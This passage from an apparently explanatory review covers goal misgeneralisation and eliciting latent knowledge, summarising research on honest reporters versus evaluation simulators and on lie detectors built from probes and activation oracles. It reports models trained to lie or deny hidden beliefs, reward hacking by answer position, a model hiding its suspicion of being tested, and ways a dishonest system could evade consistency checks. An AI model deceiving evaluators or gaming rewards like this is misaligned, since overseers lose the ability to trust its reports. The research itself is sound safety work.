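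The preferences also depended on the agent's earlier training. An agent that first learned to pursue crosses and then something else still tended to value crosses. If both targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's other feature. Brown and Young built a simple model of how these values change during training. They fitted it to agents trained on one target, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two.

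In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem and the line. Both teams trained neural networks on images with the same algorithm, PPO, so even a small change in the task can reverse a preference. Brown and Young used a single network architecture and trained each agent only once. Their results suggest that developers could learn to predict goals from training histories, which would make a strategy less indifferent in Friedl and colleagues' sense. Nobody has yet shown that such predictions work for large systems.

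*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why ties might not break evenly. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and training can change only these weights. Each weight is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and gradient ascent on the average reward R̄ changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R̄)

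where rᵢ is the policy's expected reward. Policies with less than the highest reward die out. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with more weight at the start grows faster until the others are gone.

Suppose the weather reporter starts with a weight of 50% on agreeing with the sensor, 30% on agreeing with the sunshine and 20% on always answering "sun". With a working sensor, the first two policies are right 90% of the time and the third 60%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the first has risen to 78% and the second has fallen to 21%, even though the first never scored higher than the second.

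Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model that mixed two policies. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero. One policy earned more reward on the A questions, so the two were not tied in training. But the result shows that training can change which policy a model follows without removing its ability to do otherwise.

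### A language model with two possible motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests a tie more directly. The researchers had language models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. A model could choose the cheapest crew (the "Coin" motive) or follow a set of rules that never mention cost (the "Charter" motive). In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice.

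Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained copies of the model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, a step called midtraining. They then tested the copies on cases where the motives conflict.

| Midtraining | Choices that fit it after ambiguous fine-tuning | After 2% of the examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

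In the first column of results, identical fine-tuning data led to opposite goals. What the model had learned earlier determined which goal it adopted, and in Friedl and colleagues' framework that earlier learning is part of the initial agent Γ₀. In the second column, 164 examples were enough to remove the ambiguity and largely override 190 million tokens of midtraining. A few informative examples can therefore correct a goal, though mistaken ones can also spoil it.

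Midtraining also had less influence when the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In a different model that did not reason before answering, the uplift from Charter midtraining fell from 34% to 8%. Most of these results come from one training run per condition in a simple setting, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones Baines and colleagues used.

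In another experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A. Training therefore did not distinguish answering correctly from choosing A, and the language model learned to choose by position.

### Searching for situations that separate the goals

If developers can train in situations where the goals conflict, they can remove the ambiguity. It is hard to find those situations and ensure that they influence training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an adversary look for them. One of its tests, Cheese in the Corner, can be drawn as a CID.

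| Part of the diagram | In Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|
| Chance variables | W, the walls and the mouse's starting square; C, the position of the cheese; X, the squares the mouse visits |
| Decision | D, the mouse's moves, chosen with knowledge of W and C |
| Training objective U | A reward for reaching the cheese, worth more if the mouse gets there sooner |
| Other goal Ũ | The same reward for reaching the top left corner |
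| Training distribution | C is the corner in every maze |
| Shift | A new mechanism for C, which puts the cheese elsewhere in the maze |

The diagram has the arrows W → D, C → D, W → X, D → X, X → U and C → U. The shift adds W → C, because the cheese cannot be inside a wall. In training, the same routes are best for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner, so the environment is ambiguous. After the shift, a mouse that pursues Ũ heads for the corner and gets the cheese only if it is on the way. The decision's effect on the score is mediated by X, but the impossibility lemma does not need the effect to be unmediated.

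Abdel Sadek and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes. Any positive α would remove the ambiguity if training were exactly optimal, but real training is only approximately optimal. Their first theorem covers training that gets within ε of the best average reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet this standard, because it loses at most 1 in each maze where the cheese was moved and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α.

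The same happens to the weather reporter if its sensor is inverted on 1% of training days and it can tell which days these are. Agreeing with the sensor lowers its score by 0.8 on those days, or by 0.008 averaged over all days. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score might therefore produce a reporter that always agrees with the sensor, and it would score 0.8 below the best possible where every sensor is inverted.

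Minimax regret training instead minimises the agent's regret in the environments where that regret is highest. An adversary would always give the sensor-following reporter an inverted sensor, so the loss would be 0.8 rather than 0.008. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on every mixture of the available environments. This follows because an agent that knows which environment it is in can have zero regret in all of them. The best worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that loses at most ε in any of them.

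The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot tell the environments apart. A reporter that does not know whether its sensor is inverted can do no better in the worst case than answer "sun" every day, which gives a regret of 0.3 whether or not the sensor is inverted. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can create the decisive environments and that the developers can score the agent correctly in them.

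Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes with methods that search for mazes where the agent's regret is high. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest one, which edits mazes and uses the best possible score for each, worked in all three test environments even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

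That method was given the best possible score, which developers usually don't know. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests, because high scores were hard to reach by chance in the mazes that separated the goals. If no training maze separated the goals, the search succeeded only when its edits could create one that did. This fits the impossibility lemma, since an adversary limited to ambiguous environments cannot find one that separates the goals. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped in CoinRun, but 10% was needed here, so developers cannot rely on a fixed percentage.

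### Other ways to break the tie

An agent could consider several possible goals and ask for help when they conflict. If its sensor were inverted, the weather reporter would notice that its two possible goals lead to different answers, and would ask its developers which goal they meant. Shah and colleagues warn that such an agent could be too cautious if it acted only when every goal that fits the training data agreed, or too dependent on its initial probabilities if it averaged over those goals.

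Unlabelled experience might help as well. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn in levels with the coin away from the end, without any information about rewards there. The agent can at least learn from these levels that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but it cannot learn from them which of the two the developers care about.

Developers could also give feedback on an agent's internal states, as Shah et al. and Friedl et al. suggest. The lemma covers strategies that cannot distinguish between agents that behave optimally in training, but such agents may work differently inside. Suppose developers find the weather reporter's internal estimate of the weather and change it to "no sun" while the sensor reads "sun". The reporter's answer should change if it agrees with the sunshine but not if it agrees with the sensor, so developers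 could tell which kind of reporter they have without an inverted sensor.

Finding such an estimate is not enough, because a reporter that agrees with the sensor may also estimate the weather. The developers have to show that the answer depends on the estimate, and simple edits of this kind did not reliably change GPT-OSS-20B's moves in Arghal and colleagues' grids. They can't rely on asking the system instead, since Baines and colleagues' Charter model endorsed the Charter about as often after the 2% of conflicting examples as before, although it had mostly stopped following it. Shah and colleagues add that if developers use an interpretability method to select models, they may select one whose deception the method fails to detect.

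## What if the evaluator cannot see the right answer?

For some questions, nobody can score every answer correctly in training, as developers could in most of the examples of goal misgeneralisation. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond by running a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating. A plan that tampers with the camera could get an excellent rating even if a thief takes the diamond. The model seems to have information about the tampering, since otherwise it could hardly predict what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would mean training the model to report that information.

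The obvious approach is to train the model on questions about simple plans, where people know the right answers, and hope that it also answers harder questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that could result: a direct translator, which reports what the model believes about the vault, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

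### Adding the evaluator to the diagram

Friedl and colleagues make this precise by giving the evaluator its own variable, E, the answer the evaluator considers correct. The parents of E are the variables the evaluator can observe. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

In their example, developers train an AI to say whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. Let X be the code, and let Y be 1 if the code is correct and 0 if it has a bug. We can draw the case in two ways.

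| Can the engineer see whether the code is correct? | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Yes | X → Y, X → D, Y → E, E → U, D → U |
| No | X → Y, X → D, X → E, E → U, D → U |

In the first diagram, the engineer might have a complete set of tests, while in the second they have to judge by reading the code. Going from the first diagram to the second is a distributional shift that gives E a new mechanism with different parents. This shift could happen when the engineer moves from ordinary code, where they notice every bug, to adversarial code written to hide its bugs.

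The second diagram has no directed path from Y to U, so an agent could get full marks without knowing whether any of the code works. ELK assumes the agent has learned this some other way, for example because the developers also trained it to write working programs.

### Truthfulness and honesty

An answer is truthful if it is true, so D = Y. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess. Formally, the answer y is honest if

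P̂(Y = y | pa_D) ≥ P̂(Y = ŷ | pa_D) for every possible answer ŷ

where P̂ is the probability in the agent's subjective model and pa_D is what the agent observes. A policy is truthful or honest if all its answers are, and an agent is truthful or honest if its policy is so under every shift.

A weather reporter that has the right model and repeats its sensor's reading is always honest, but its answers are true only 90% of the time. A reporter that believes its sensor is only 55% accurate honestly answers "sun" after a reading of "no sun", and that answer is wrong 85.7% of the time. If it repeated the reading instead, it would be right more often but dishonest.

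This definition requires only a best guess, so a reporter that is 51% sure of sunshine and one that is 99% sure are both honest if they answer "sun". Friedl and colleagues note that asking how likely sunshine is would need a different definition of honesty.

Honest answers are always true if the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent with low regret under enough shifts has a nearly accurate model. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, it assigns the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Kδ, where the constant K depends on the environment. If Kδ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. For instance, if K is 20, a regret below 0.025 is enough. K grows with the number of variables that affect Y, and is larger if the agent makes some observations only rarely.

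Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when these conditions fail. If the evaluator always knows the truth, an answer's expected score is the probability that it is true, so the agent does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely. But real evaluators make mistakes.

### Mistakes that the agent can predict

Suppose that a piece of code is correct, has an obvious bug or has a subtle bug. The agent can tell these apart, but the engineer thinks that code with a subtle bug is correct. Here are three sets of code snippets, with made-up percentages.

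| Set | Correct | Obvious bug | Subtle bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Mixed | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Adversarial | 40% | 10% | 50% |

We can compare an honest agent with one that always gives the answer the engineer will think is right. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

| Set | Honest agent: true answers | Honest agent: score | Simulator: true answers | Simulator: score |
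|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the developers train on the mixed set, the simulator gets the higher score. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem on evaluators generalises this: if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, for some observation the agent can make,

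the most likely value of E given pa_D ≠ the most likely value of Y given pa_D

In the proof, the agent scores by agreeing with the evaluator, so its optimal answer is the evaluator's most likely verdict. A capable agent has an accurate model, so it believes that a different answer is true, which makes its answer dishonest. The claim about its belief requires the agent's model to cover Y, which the second diagram above does not guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the answer affects only the score, so it does not directly cover an AI whose approval puts code into use.

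The theorem also applies only to agents with the best possible score. If subtle bugs made up only 0.1% of the training set, an honest agent would score 99.9%, and training that stopped within one percentage point of the best score could still produce that agent. Rare mistakes may therefore not be enough to make an honest agent dishonest, just as rare examples were often not enough to correct a wrong goal in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

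### Why random mistakes do less harm

Now suppose the engineer recognises every bug but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The agent cannot predict when this will happen, so its best policy is to tell the truth and score 90%. The engineer makes twice as many mistakes as on the mixed set, but the agent has no reason to be dishonest. Christiano and colleagues write that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will favour the human simulator. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, only mistakes that the agent can predict have this effect.

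Whether the agent can predict the evaluator's errors depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the weather reporter's evaluator sees only the sensor, so E = M, while the reporter sees only the sky. The evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, but the reporter does not know when, so it does best by reporting the sky, for a score of 0.9. If the developers also let the reporter see the sensor, it can score 1 by repeating the sensor's reading, so it now has an incentive to report dishonestly when it can see that the reading is wrong.

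Mistakes can also be partly random. If the engineer misses 40% of subtle bugs, an agent that is certain of such a bug should still report it, because the engineer will probably agree. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance of a subtle bug and a 30% chance that the code is correct. The engineer will then say "correct" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the agent gets a higher expected score by saying "correct".

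### An evaluator that is perfect in training

If the developers train only on ordinary code, the honest agent and the simulator both score 100%. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. Training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution, and if the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

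The theorem follows from the impossibility lemma for goal misgeneralisation. The goals of giving the true answer and agreeing with the evaluator have the same optimal policies in training, but different answers satisfy them when the evaluator is wrong. The simulator gets half of the adversarial snippets wrong, and it would get every snippet wrong under a shift that gave them all a subtle bug.

This conclusion is weaker than the first theorem's, because training may also produce an honest agent. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two agents gradient descent would find. They suggest training several different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering, which would help if at least one were honest.

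The condition on the evaluator is hard to avoid, because an evaluator would have to be right under every possible shift. Developers have a better chance of avoiding the indifference condition if they can find something besides the evaluator's verdicts that favours honest agents.

### Why scoring rules and auctions do not solve the problem

Statisticians have long known how to reward honest forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster maximises their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For example, a reporter that gives a probability p of sun might score 1 − (Y − p)², where Y is 1 if it is sunny and 0 if it is not. If it believes that the probability is 0.931, its best report is 0.931.

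But somebody has to know Y to calculate this score. If the developers use the engineer's verdict E in place of the truth, the rule rewards the agent for predicting E accurately. An agent that is certain that the code has a subtle bug and that the engineer will miss it then maximizes its score by reporting that the code is correct with probability 1.

Scoring rules also usually score a whole probability distribution, whereas ELK requires a plain statement such as "the sun is shining". Friedl and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value in general. This does not matter for yes-or-no questions, because scoring the right answer 1 and the wrong one 0 gives the more likely answer the higher expected score.

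Auctions can also reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at €100 cannot gain by bidding €120. The higher bid changes the result only if the best rival bid is between €100 and €120, and then the winner pays more than the painting is worth to them.

This works because the bidder already wants the painting and the auctioneer hands it over. A deployed AI system may receive no reward for its answers. ELK therefore requires training to shape the agent's goals so that it answers honestly even when it gains nothing by doing so.

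### Approaches that the theorems do not rule out

Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the value of a single variable, which excludes questions about what causes what, for example. They also assume that the developers and the agent share a vocabulary, which rules out ontology mismatch. Their theorems on evaluators cover training that rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, but developers could use other kinds of evidence.

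One option is to check whether answers to different questions are consistent. In an example by Christiano and colleagues, plans with a certain feature lead to tampering 49% of the time and to a safe diamond 1% of the time. The AI knows this, but people do not know that the feature matters. When the camera shows the diamond in its place, a human simulator considers tampering and a safe diamond equally good explanations. Over all such plans, it reports each 25% of the time but both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, with no such correlation. Developers could penalise the correlation without knowing what happened in any particular case. However, Christiano and colleagues also describe how a dishonest system could adjust its answers to hide the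 correlation.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its oversight is, and later asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the code example, the labels could come from engineers who miss 60%, 30% or 10% of subtle bugs, and developers could then ask for the verdict of an engineer who misses none. But because no training label comes from such an engineer, a model that imitates the best engineer in the training data fits that data as well as one that extrapolates to the correct verdict.

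*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor to distinguish a factual statement from a report that somebody made the statement. People could then ask whether a piece of code is correct instead of what an engineer would say about it. The paper acknowledges that some of the predictor's beliefs might be impossible to express in words.

Developers can also train a model without any external labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), one such method reached 80% accuracy on a task where people were right about 60% of the time, and did as well as training on correct labels. But it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. For example, it could not learn a preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference was unrelated to what the model already treated as a good poem.

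This limitation could be serious for ELK, because what an evaluator would say may be more salient to a model than what is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised elicitation techniques on datasets built so that some other feature was more salient than truth, on unbalanced training sets, and on questions to which the model could give no well-defined answer. None of the techniques performed reliably on any of these three challenges.

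### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers have also used probes to try to read beliefs from a model's activations, but the probes' training data can be ambiguous too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

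Jayabahu tested such probes on Gemma-2-9B, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case where the bit is 1 higher than a random case where it is 0. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Conversations used to train the probe | AUROC for the true bit, with rivals |
|---|---|
| Allies only | 0.006 |
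| Allies and rivals | 1.000 |

The first probe was almost perfectly wrong, which means it tracked the answer the game called for, with an AUROC of 0.994 for that answer. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. Good results on cases developers can check therefore do not show that a probe will find the truth in other cases.

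The second probe in the table shows that the true bit was present in the activations, but training it required labelled examples of lies, which developers facing ELK may not have. It also had about twice as many training examples as the first. The prompt contained the bit, so the probe may just have found a copy of the prompt. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe could still recover it, though only from deeper layers. Pushing the reward-trained model's activations along the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model used this information to choose its answers.

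*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where, given the prompt, false statements were expected.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a broader test at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers prompted 31 models to lie and trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One of the trained models believed that its user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it did not know the user's gender. The researchers confirmed such beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. The table gives median balanced accuracy (the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers) for the trained models and the models they started from.

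| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. More generally, researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they can recognise in some other way, because they need to know what a model believes to know that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current method can justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think detectors might still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

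Other tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested one of these oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals.

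Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) improved the training of activation oracles and raised the average score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often made things up. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

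Activation oracles learn partly from questions whose answers researchers know, so they may not generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues mostly avoid training on questions with known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, so nobody has to judge whether the description is true.

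They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 to find out whether it suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 its output never mentioned the suspicion. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, and the two flagged sessions were both about designing evaluations.

In another experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of an activation to mention a penalty instead of a reward, and changed the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the original description captured something the model was using.

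The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly to check their other claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods. In the code example, a description that mentioned a subtle bug would give the engineer a reason to look again, and confirming a bug is often easier than finding one.
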